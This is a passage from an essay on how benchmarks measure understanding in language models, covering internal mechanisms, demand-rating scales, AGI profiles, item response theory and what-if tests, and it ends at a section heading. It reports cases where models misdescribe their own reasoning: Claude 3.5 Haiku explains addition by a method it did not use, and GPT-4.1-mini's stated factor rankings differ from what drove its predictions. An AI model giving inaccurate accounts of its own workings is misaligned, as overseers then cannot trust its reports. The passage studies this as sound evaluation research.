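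The upper tiers build on the lower ones, so a model can have the concepts of a subject without the facts, or many of the facts without the principles. Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model keeps its simpler mechanisms when it develops better ones. A researcher who finds a good mechanism inside a model therefore still needs to find out whether it produced the answer.

### Many mechanisms behind one answer

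In their 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's jurors read the notes on the table, work on whatever catches their attention and add their own notes. Some are experts, and others judge witnesses by their manner. No one leads the jury, but it has to give a single verdict on the last day. Each day stands for a layer of the model, the notes for features and the verdict for the next token. Queloz and Beckmann call this arrangement "polyphonic", after the critic Mikhail Bakhtin's description of the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels.

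One simple example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses only the final digits to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they give the correct answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model correctly describes the method taught in schools (add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens), although it used a different method.

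A teacher would reasonably take that explanation from a child as evidence of how the child did the sum. In Claude, separate mechanisms seem to produce the sum and the explanation, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Giving credit for the explanation would reward Claude for knowing the school method, which it does, but wouldn't test whether it can carry the method out.

A model may also have several mechanisms that can do the same job. Researchers searched GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, for a set of connections that could perform a given task by itself. They repeated the search twenty times, discouraging reuse of connections they had already found, and found several sets with little overlap. In other experiments on GPT-2, they suppressed a part of the model that helps it complete a sentence with the right person's name, and parts in later layers took over.

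### Why right and wrong answers both hide their causes

Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to predict the next turn in taxi journeys through Manhattan, given the start, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly all of its predicted turns were legal, but some implied streets that couldn't exist, such as one that passed over other streets. The model also did much worse when the researchers repeatedly forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that it was very far from having learned the city's street map.

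Queloz, Beckmann and a colleague later examined the inside of this model and recovered an accurate map of Manhattan. The errors came from a separate mechanism that tracks the taxi's position. On journeys like those in the training data, it marked the position clearly. On detours and much longer journeys, the signal was too weak, and noise built up until the model sometimes placed the taxi at the wrong intersection. It then applied the map to that intersection and produced a turn that was impossible at the real one.

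A model can also have a mechanism that works properly but is outweighed by others. The argument "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" is absurd but valid, assuming that apples exist. Researchers found a circuit in a language model that correctly evaluates such arguments by their logical form. Other mechanisms respond to whether the content is plausible and often outweigh this circuit, so the model is less likely to accept the argument about apples than an equally valid one about edible fruits. In a different task, checking that brackets match, researchers raised a model's accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by strengthening reliable mechanisms it already had.

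Right answers can be just as misleading. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did so reliably. But certain actors' names appeared mostly in positive training reviews, and others mostly in negative ones. The model had learned to use the names, so swapping one actor's name for another often reversed its classification. On reviews with the same pattern, its score would have looked like that of a model that understood them.

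Queloz and Beckmann list several possible causes of a wrong answer, which call for different remedies:

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a sound mechanism | A network that has only memorised sums | More pretraining |
| The mechanism stays inactive | Arithmetic shortcuts in Llama 3 that respond only to certain numbers | Better coordination through later training |
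| The mechanism starts from wrong information | The taxi model's map | Better coordination through later training |
| Other mechanisms outweigh it | The argument about apples | Better coordination through later training |
| The model has too little room to calculate | An immediate answer to a long problem | More intermediate steps |

Looking inside the model helps, but it can also mislead. If researchers find a sound circuit and later see that it is inactive, they may conclude that the model is now answering without understanding, even though another sound circuit may have taken over. They may also find a crude shortcut and wrongly assume that the answer can't reflect understanding. In the addition example, Claude's rough estimate becomes reliable when combined with the final digit. Requiring every contributing mechanism to be sound on its own would mean denying that Claude has a sound way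 to add 36 and 59.

### Depth and hold

Queloz and Beckmann use these cases to separate two qualities that a test score combines. The depth of a model's understanding depends on how accurate and general its mechanisms are. The hold of that understanding is how reliably the model applies those mechanisms correctly and how reliably they control its output. The taxi model's understanding of Manhattan is fairly deep but has a weak hold outside familiar journeys.

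They don't give a formula, but a simplified one makes the problem for a single score clear. Let d be the share of questions for which a model has a sound mechanism, and let c be the share of those on which that mechanism determines the answer. On all other questions the model relies on shortcuts, which are right with probability s. Then:

expected score = dc + s(1 − dc)

| | d (depth) | c (hold) | s (shortcuts) | Expected score |
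|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Model B | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 60% |
| Model C | 0 | – | 0.6 | 60% |

A single score can't distinguish between three models that reach it in different ways. Model A has sound mechanisms for part of the subject and always uses them. Model B has them for the whole subject but often fails to use them. Model C has none and relies on misleading patterns in the questions. Better coordination of its mechanisms could raise B's score to 100% but wouldn't help A or C. If the misleading patterns disappeared, C's score could collapse while the other two stayed the same.

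Behaviour can still offer clues. Rewording a question without changing its answer tends to expose a weak hold on the subject, and unfamiliar cases tend to expose shortcuts. Queloz and Beckmann accept such evidence as a guide but not as proof, since a model may perform unevenly because its understanding is shallow but firmly held, or because it is deep but weakly held.

### Was GPT-4o's understanding of rhyme an illusion?

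The two groups of researchers draw different conclusions from the poem in which "soft" followed "out". Mancoridis and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's correct explanation of the rhyme scheme was a facade, and not the evidence of understanding it would be in a person. Queloz and Beckmann reply that there was something behind the facade, because the model could both explain the scheme and recognise that the words didn't rhyme. They suggest that its understanding may have been real but failed to control what it wrote.

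The theory of potemkins doesn't account for a model that contradicts itself. It gives each model one interpretation of a concept, a function that labels every text as valid or invalid. But GPT-4o offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out" and then denied that it was one, and no single function can give the same pair of words both labels. If the inconsistency is real, GPT-4o has several conflicting interpretations of rhyme rather than a single wrong one.

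The more generous reading may still be wrong. Queloz and Beckmann admit that the model could also behave this way if it had no suitable mechanism at all for writing rhymes. Recognising that two words don't rhyme is easier than finding a word that rhymes, fits the line and makes sense. GPT-4o might have had a good mechanism for recognising failed rhymes but none for writing successful ones.

Some evidence from other models supports the poor-coordination explanation. Researchers found that a reasoning model's written working consists of a small set of moves, such as planning, checking and going back, and that the corresponding patterns of activity already existed in the base model. They trained a simple program to choose the next move and push the base model towards it, which closed most of the gap between the two models. So the base model could already make the moves but didn't reliably make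 them at the right time. The consistency results from the Potemkin study also support this explanation, since the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted themselves. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which isn't a reasoning model, also did fairly well on that test, and DeepSeek-R1's failures at editing show that consistent models can still misuse a concept. Researchers could test the coordination explanation by having GPT-4o list possible rhymes before writing each line. If it then succeeded, that would be strong evidence that it already had the means to find them.

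The disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means. For Hills, understanding includes being able to apply an explanation to similar cases, so a model that explains rhyme schemes but can't follow one falls short of understanding them, whatever the cause of the failure. Queloz and Beckmann define understanding relative to a task and a range of cases. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from sound mechanisms that it has applied correctly and that control the result. On this definition, GPT-4o may well have understood the rhyme scheme when explaining it but not when writing the poem.

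This description of the failure is more useful because it distinguishes what the model can do from what it can't. The word "illusion" does capture the risk that a user will hear the explanation and assume the poem will rhyme. Both groups would warn users against assuming that.

### Are people any different, and are larger models?

Human minds may not be unified either. Psychologists and philosophers have long described them as collections of processes, and the brain often has more than one way to do the same thing. People who feel sure they understand a familiar device often discover that they know only parts of how it works when they try to explain it. If we still say that people understand things, a similar lack of unity may not rule out understanding in models.

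Queloz and Beckmann agree that human minds are divided, but they say that people's different abilities go together reliably enough for the usual assumptions to work, partly because people use outside help to organise what they know. For example, an adult who remembers only fragments of Kepler's laws but has to explain them to her children can use pen and paper to try to predict where a planet will be, and revise her account until it is consistent. They think language models can gain from similar help, such as space for intermediate working, but don't yet coordinate their abilities as reliably as people do.

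This reply makes the difference between people and models a matter of degree, and it needs evidence about how large that difference is. Examples of models making odd mistakes don't show this, because people make odd mistakes too. A direct comparison would give people and models the same definition, classification and writing tasks and measure how often each succeeded at one task but failed at another.

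A second objection is that most of the internal evidence comes from small or old models, such as GPT-2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The strongest models are much larger, so they may have more room to memorise, and nobody can reverse-engineer them completely. Queloz and Beckmann answer that larger models seem, if anything, better at finding general solutions. They cite research suggesting that extra size makes it easier for training to escape poor solutions, that simple solutions make up a larger share of the possibilities in a big network, and that spare capacity lets a model learn rare tasks that a small one would fail to learn. They also think that investigating one type of task is often enough, without reverse-engineering the whole model. Developers increasingly include evidence of this kind in the reports they publish with new models.

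These are good reasons to expect sound mechanisms in large models, but the argument about scale gives less reason to expect those mechanisms to work together. A larger model might coordinate its abilities much better than GPT-2 does, or it might have many more mechanisms that can interfere with one another. The clearest evidence here that the strongest models of late 2026 have separate abilities is behavioural. Fable 5.1 can answer more questions correctly than Carbon can, but it is much worse at declining the ones it can't.

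## How do evaluations that report several dimensions work?

A profile is a set of separate scores, one for each dimension, that are not combined into a total. Fable 5.1's accuracy and hallucination rate form a profile with two dimensions. To choose the dimensions for fuller profiles, researchers have tried starting from what each question requires, from a theory of human intelligence, and from patterns in the models' answers.

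### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The method places questions and models on the same 18 scales, so that people can compare what a question requires with what a model can do. Nature published a revised version of the paper under the same title in 2026.

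| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one doesn't know, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences, everyday knowledge, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences |
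| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared before), volume (how long a competent person would need) |

Each scale has a written guide that describes levels from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to 5 and above. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

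GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and then settled on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues:

1. run the model on all the questions;
2. keep only the questions for which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring;
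3. plot the share of right answers at each level and fit an S-shaped curve;
4. find the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's ability.

For Llama-3.1-405B and the natural sciences, the second step left 3,785 questions. The model got 62% of them right, and its ability was 4.3. If somebody added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, unlike a score on the Epoch index or a level of a general factor.

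The second step separates the abilities only partly. It keeps questions that are equally demanding on two scales, so a question that rates 4 for both natural science and logic counts towards both. A model that fails such questions because of poor logic will also get a lower score for its knowledge of science. Abstraction and logic are particularly hard to tell apart, because most questions that demand a lot of abstraction also demand a lot of logic.

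Still, the profiles can explain results that look contradictory. One small DeepSeek model got 90.5% on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. People could cite the first result as proof that it can reason and the second as proof that it can't. Zhou and colleagues put its quantitative reasoning at 4.5 and its logical reasoning at 4.3. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2 quantitative reasoning and level 1 logical reasoning, while the hard olympiad problems require around level 4 or 5 of each. The model also did slightly worse on GPQA (59.1%) than on the easy part of OlymMATH (61.8%). GPQA requires less reasoning, but it also requires knowledge of the natural and applied sciences.

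Across the 15 models tested, larger models scored higher on the knowledge scales, while models trained to reason step by step scored higher on logic and quantitative reasoning. A developer could use this to decide whether to make a weak model larger or train it more on reasoning.

The ratings also show what existing benchmarks measure. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the makers of 14 benchmarks set out to test with the abilities that the questions turned out to test. Nine of the benchmarks had no overlap between the two, and the highest overlap was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench. A benchmark with no overlap may still require the abilities it was meant to test, because Zhou and colleagues want a benchmark to cover a wide range of demand levels on its target ability. For example, a benchmark with uniformly easy questions about time can fail as a test of reasoning about time,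 even though every question requires some of it.

### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. For each model, they trained a simple program on that model's past results. The program takes a question's 18 ratings, plus a number for how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly.

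They measured the quality of the predictions with a statistic called AUROC, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one that it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. For comparison, they trained a language model to make the same predictions directly from the text of the questions.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Language model reading the text |
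|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings do as well as the language model on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones, and the program that uses them trains in seconds instead of hundreds of hours. But the predictions are worse on unfamiliar tasks, where a buyer would need them most. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 88% for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure probably refers to their AUROCs on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87, which don't measure the percentage of correct predictions.

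Zhou and colleagues found that the six most informative ratings predicted almost as well as all 18. Good predictions from the full set are therefore weak evidence that models have 18 separate abilities, though the other 12 ratings may still help explain a failure.

The first version of ADeLe has few questions at level 5 or above, all 15 models are now old, and the scales cover only text. The scales are also rather broad for measuring one subject. Medicine shares a knowledge scale with law, business and agriculture, so a model that knew a lot of law and little medicine could get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since used the ratings to study models' propensities (what they tend to do) as well as their capabilities.

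### A list of abilities from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, the paper takes its dimensions from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

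According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are physical or sensory, such as smell and touch. They arrived at ten domains, each worth 10% of the total:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
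| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The profile is informative. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 at mathematics and reasoning, but neither model could learn something new and keep it. (These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, so they shouldn't be applied to current ones.)

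Hendrycks and colleagues then add the ten domain scores together, which brings back the problems of a composite index. A model with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would get 90%, although a person who couldn't form new memories would struggle to do most jobs. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so it would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

The total also depends on how the researchers divided up the abilities. The version of the theory with 16 abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If we merge them and give the resulting nine domains equal weight, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to 61% and GPT-4's only from 27% to 28%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the theory fixes the list of domains, but the researchers who apply it still choose the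 weights, the rule for combining scores and how to adapt human tests to machines.

This profile isn't suited to measuring how well a model understands a subject. All of science counts for 2% of the total score, as one of five parts of general knowledge, and GPT-4 already gets full marks. A model that understood physics far better than GPT-4 could not score higher in science. This limit is reasonable for a comparison with an ordinary educated adult, but it means the profile can't distinguish one expert from another.

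### Do human categories fit models?

A list of human abilities may not be the right one for evaluating a machine. Zhou and colleagues also drew on psychology, but they left out working memory and processing speed because they think neither is very informative about AI systems. Those two domains make up a fifth of the AGI score.

Sühr and colleagues make a broader objection, based on measurement invariance, the requirement described earlier that a test work in the same way for every group. One way to check for it is to write each answer as:

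Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

- **Xᵢ** is the answer to question i.
- **ξ** is the test-taker's level of the attribute.
- **λᵢ** is the question's loading, or how strongly the answer depends on the attribute.
- **αᵢ** is the answer to expect when ξ is zero.
- **εᵢ** is everything else that affects the answer.

Researchers estimate the intercepts (α) and loadings (λ) separately for people and models. If either differs between the two groups, the test isn't invariant. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only the loadings to match.

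Sühr and colleagues tried this with a personality questionnaire. One question, meant to measure open-mindedness, asks whether the person "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in answers. When they gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. GPT-4's answers depended almost as much on the scale for neuroticism, so they don't seem to be determined by the same thing as people's answers.

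This study illustrates the method well, but it is only indirect evidence against a list of cognitive abilities because it concerns personality and a single model from 2023, GPT-4. It also treats repeated runs of the model as if they were different people, and the researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 questions because the model answered each of them the same way every time. Ilić and Gignac's failure to fit models' benchmark scores to a theory of human abilities, mentioned earlier, is more relevant, but they used existing benchmarks that weren't designed to measure the theory's categories.

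Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they define AGI by comparison with people, so a list of what people can do is the natural checklist. A machine could pass every test on it without solving the tasks as people do. This defence justifies the checklist, but not using the scores to predict how a model will do on unfamiliar tasks. Psychologists can make such predictions from a person's reasoning score because research has shown that people who do well on some reasoning tasks tend to do well on others. Without similar research on models, GPT-5's 7 for reasoning mainly shows which tasks it passed. Sühr and colleagues would rather develop new categories for models from scratch, since researchers can change a model's training or its questions and observe the effect.

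### Inferring abilities from the answers

Researchers can use a statistical method to find the dimensions instead of choosing them in advance. *BenchMIRT* (2026), by the non-profit research institute Ai2, does this with individual questions rather than whole benchmarks. It uses the results of 100 models on over 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks measure reasoning and ten measure safety, for example whether a model refuses to help with a crime.

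The method is multidimensional item response theory, an extension of the theory behind the Epoch index. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives the standard formula, which looks like this with two dimensions:

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)

- **θ₁** and **θ₂** are the model's levels of the two abilities.
- **a₁** and **a₂** are the question's discriminations, or how much each ability helps with it.
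- **b** is the question's difficulty.
- **σ** is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch index.

A computer estimates all of these together from the record of right and wrong answers. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. For example, a question about the right dose of a drug requires knowledge of the drug (θ₁) and some arithmetic (θ₂). Suppose both discriminations are 1 and the difficulty is 2. The last column of the table uses a different formula, σ(θ₁ − 1) × σ(θ₂ − 1), in which a model needs both abilities to succeed.

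| | Knowledge (θ₁) | Arithmetic (θ₂) | Standard formula | Both abilities needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 3 | 0 | 73% | 24% |
| Model Y | 0 | 3 | 73% | 24% |
| Model Z | 1.5 | 1.5 | 73% | 39% |

The standard formula gives all three models the same chance. This is hard to believe for model Y, which can't work out the safe dose from arithmetic alone. The second formula is more realistic here and favours Z, which is reasonably good at both. Zhou and colleagues reason the same way when they attribute a failure to the one ability that fell short. The standard formula suits questions that a model can answer in more than one way, for instance by remembering the answer or working it out.

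Ai2's program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety, without any information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found the same two each time Ai2 repeated the analysis. The table shows how strongly some of the benchmark scores correlate with each dimension.

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
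| WildJailbreak | Resistance to manipulative prompts | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The last column has minus signs because higher values on the safety dimension apparently mean less safe models, so a strong negative correlation means that the benchmark does measure safety. The direction of an inferred dimension is arbitrary, since reversing the sign of every θ₂ and every a₂ leaves the predictions the same.

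Scores on BBQ, the bias test discussed earlier, again track reasoning. WMDP tests whether a model lacks knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system, and models that reason better do worse on it. A developer who averaged WMDP with other safety benchmarks would partly reward models for being less capable.

Some benchmarks also combine prompts that measure different things. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts, 250 are harmless requests that a model should answer, and success on those is more closely related to reasoning than to safety. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted song lyrics, which have much less to do with safety than its requests for phishing emails. XSTest has similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and its scores correlate about equally with both dimensions. The overall score on any of these benchmarks doesn't show which kind of prompt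 a model failed.

### Naming what the method finds

The statistical analysis doesn't determine the dimensions' names or directions. People choose the names by looking at which questions go with which dimension, and a different set of questions can produce different dimensions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models and found three dimensions: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Safety can look like one dimension in an analysis that also includes six reasoning benchmarks, but it can split into several when all the questions are about safety.

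The same would probably happen with understanding. In Ai2's analysis, MMLU-Pro's questions on medicine, law and physics all count towards general reasoning. To find out whether recall and counterfactual reasoning are separate abilities within medicine, someone would have to analyse many medical questions of both kinds, using models that differ in the relevant ways. The earlier disagreement about whether benchmark scores contain one factor or eight suggests that the answer could depend on which questions and models are used.

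Ai2's data are also unusual, with 100 models and 34,000 questions, whereas a human exam may have thousands of candidates and a hundred questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often don't resemble the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard methods. The models Ai2 analysed all came out by March 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

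Two dimensions help predict which questions a model will fail, but one number is enough to rank models. Ai2 tested BenchMIRT by predicting whether models would get held-back questions right. Its predictions were correct 79% of the time, compared with 70% when assuming that a model does as well on each question as it does on the whole benchmark. The plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking the models on held-back questions.

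### Does an average represent its parts?

Someone who publishes a single score could at least report whether it hides large differences between parts of the benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure called Harmony, which is meant to be close to 1 when a model does about equally well in all parts of a benchmark and the parts are of similar size. The paper gives the example of a biology benchmark dominated by microbiology. A model that is good only at microbiology would get a high overall score, and readers would think it knew biology.

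To calculate Harmony, they first sort the questions into groups. They don't use topic labels, but put two questions together if the model spreads its probabilities over possible answers in a similar way for both. Then, for k groups:

Kᵢ = exp(−((Aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

Harmony = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

- **Aᵢ** is the model's accuracy in group i, and **μ** is its average over the whole benchmark.
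- **wᵢ** is the group's share of the questions.
- **b** sets how far from the average counts as far. It is about 1.5 times the typical distance between a group's accuracy and the median group's, with a minimum of two percentage points.
- **Kᵢ** is 1 for a group whose accuracy equals the average and shrinks towards 0 as the gap grows.

The last line is the entropy of the shares pᵢ, a measure of how evenly they are spread. It reaches 1 when all the shares are equal.

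Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was among the less balanced benchmarks because biology questions outweigh those on physics, chemistry and geography. They then removed questions that were very similar to others, taking more from the benchmarks with low Harmony. The models' accuracies changed significantly on those benchmarks but barely changed on the ones with high Harmony. A low value therefore seems to indicate that the average depends on an uneven mix of questions. Harmony rose with model size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fell in the Qwen and Llama families.

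The formula has some odd consequences, though. Here are four made-up models, each with an average of 70% on a benchmark with three parts:

| Sizes of the parts | Accuracy in each part | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70%, 70%, 70% | 1.00 |
| Equal | 90%, 70%, 50% | 0.98 |
| Equal | 72%, 72%, 66% | 0.72 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.58 |

The second model is far more uneven than the third but has a much higher Harmony, because b grows with the typical gap. When most parts differ widely, wide differences count as normal. In the last row, every part's score equals the average, and Harmony is low only because the parts differ in size. With two parts of equal size, Harmony is always 1, even for the model in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' example that gets 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology. Harmony is useful as a prompt to look more closely at a benchmark, but a model's lowest score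 and the gap between its highest and lowest scores are better guides to how uneven it is.

### What a profile costs and who chooses the weights

A profile needs enough questions on every dimension, so it probably takes more work than a single score, though the difference may be smaller than it seems. Researchers need to rate a question's demands only once, and Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles from a reduced set of questions. *Scales++* (2025) uses their scales to choose small subsets of benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) combines item response models, including a multidimensional one, with statistical criteria for choosing which questions to give a model. For several safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten questions when they chose each one based on the model's earlier answers. These shorter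 tests rely on patterns in past results, so they are least reliable for a model that doesn't fit those patterns, such as one trained on past test questions.

The other objection is that a profile leaves the reader to decide how much each score matters. A hospital with 18 scores for each of five models still has to choose a model, and as earlier examples showed, the ranking can depend on the weights. The hospital could avoid setting weights by hand by using Zhou and colleagues' method. It would collect a few hundred questions from its own work, rate their demands and estimate how many each model would get right. The demands of the work would then determine how much each ability matters. But a simple count of correct answers treats every error alike, so the hospital would still have to decide how many badly written letters are as serious as one wrong dose.

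## What would a test of understanding in one subject have to capture?

Several accounts of understanding lead to the same kind of exam question, which changes one condition and asks what would happen. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, go further and argue that understanding is the ability to answer such questions correctly. They call correct answers a "natural measure" of understanding, so a person who can give more of them, and more precise ones, understands more. An examiner can check the answers without knowing what goes on in the candidate's mind.

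Counting correct answers can overstate understanding, though. A spreadsheet with the formula for a pendulum's period (the time it takes to swing there and back) can give infinitely many correct answers, because the formula works for any length and any strength of gravity. But it can't be used to work out what happens when the string snaps. Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* suggests a rough measure that works better because it considers how diverse the questions are as well as how many a person can answer. Someone still has to decide which questions differ enough to count separately.

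### One scale or several?

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski divide this ability into five partly independent dimensions. An explanation is more powerful if it still holds when background conditions change, gives precise answers, is factually accurate, connects with other knowledge, and is easy for people to use. These qualities often conflict. For example, a simple model of how cities become segregated applies to many cities but can't predict how segregated any one city will be. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also say that some what-if answers matter more than others, for theory or for practice, so their measure needs weights, like the composite indices described earlier.

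Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, turn the idea into a plan for an exam. (De Regt is one of the colleagues.) The exam has three levels:

- **What-questions** ask for information, such as the charge of the electron.
- **Why-questions** ask for an explanation. Some are contrastive, such as why one patient recovered with a treatment and another didn't. An examiner can choose an unusual comparison so that candidates can't answer from memory.
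- **What-if questions** change something. The change may be to a quantity in the system, such as the stiffness of a spring, or it may come from outside, as when the spring breaks.

A candidate's score is the number of correct answers, with some questions counting more than others. Barman and colleagues have not built the benchmark, but they call on scientists in each field to write the questions and keep the answers off the internet.

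They argue that anyone who can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions, but not the other way round. If so, each level includes those below it, and a single number, the highest level reached, would describe a candidate fairly well. This may be roughly true of people. But the spreadsheet answers what-if questions and can't explain anything, and Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly while describing a method it hadn't used. Since a model can skip a level, its highest level doesn't show which lower ones it has reached.

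When de Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, extended the method to technology, they concluded that different roles require different what-if questions. A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not to repair it. Applied to a pendulum clock, their three roles would need questions like these:

- **Operating:** What should the owner do if the clock runs slow in hot weather? (Raise the weight, which shortens the pendulum.)
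- **Designing:** What would change if the rod were wood instead of steel? (Heat would lengthen it less, but damp would affect it more.)
- **Devising new uses:** Could the clock keep time on a ship? (Not well, because the rocking would disturb the swing.)

An owner might be able to answer only the first question and an engineer only the second, so neither would dominate the other in the sense used earlier. What-if questions therefore give examiners a common format for testing understanding, but not a single scale for measuring it.

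### Did the model rely on the right things?

A correct what-if answer can still come from a shortcut. One way to check is to compare the factors a model calls important with the ones that affect its answers. Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, did this with nine models and 15 datasets, in a test they call STaDS. In one dataset, each row describes a patient, and the model has to predict whether the patient has diabetes. The test has three steps:

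1. The model predicts the outcomes, which gives an accuracy score.
2. The model ranks the factors, such as age and blood pressure, by importance.
3. The researchers remove one factor at a time and measure how far the accuracy falls. A large fall means that the model relied on that factor.

They then compare the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + dₘ²) / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of factors and dᵢ is the difference between factor i's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The researchers also ranked the factors by how strongly each is associated with the outcome in the data. The table shows how well the models' stated rankings agreed with each of the other rankings.

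| Dataset | Model | Stated and actual reliance | Stated reliance and association in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | GPT-4.1-mini | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| Diabetes | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 0.95 | −0.29 |
| Breast cancer | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Breast cancer | DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Iris flowers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 1.00 |

GPT-4.1-mini ranked the factors much as a statistician would, but its predictions depended on other things. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can be accurate even when its account of what drives its decisions is wrong.

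The design is good, but the evidence for that conclusion is weak. The prompt asked which factors were most important for predicting the outcome, not which ones the model had used, so GPT-4.1-mini may have answered the question correctly. Removing one factor can also understate its role. If a table records education both as a qualification and as a number of years, a model can predict just as well with either column removed. The iris data has only four factors, so a random ranking would agree at least as well as Gemini's about one time in six. Only four of the 18 model-dataset pairings that the researchers highlight show statistically significant agreement between stated and actual reliance. A better version would ask models what they had relied on and remove related factors together.

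### Scoring the steps

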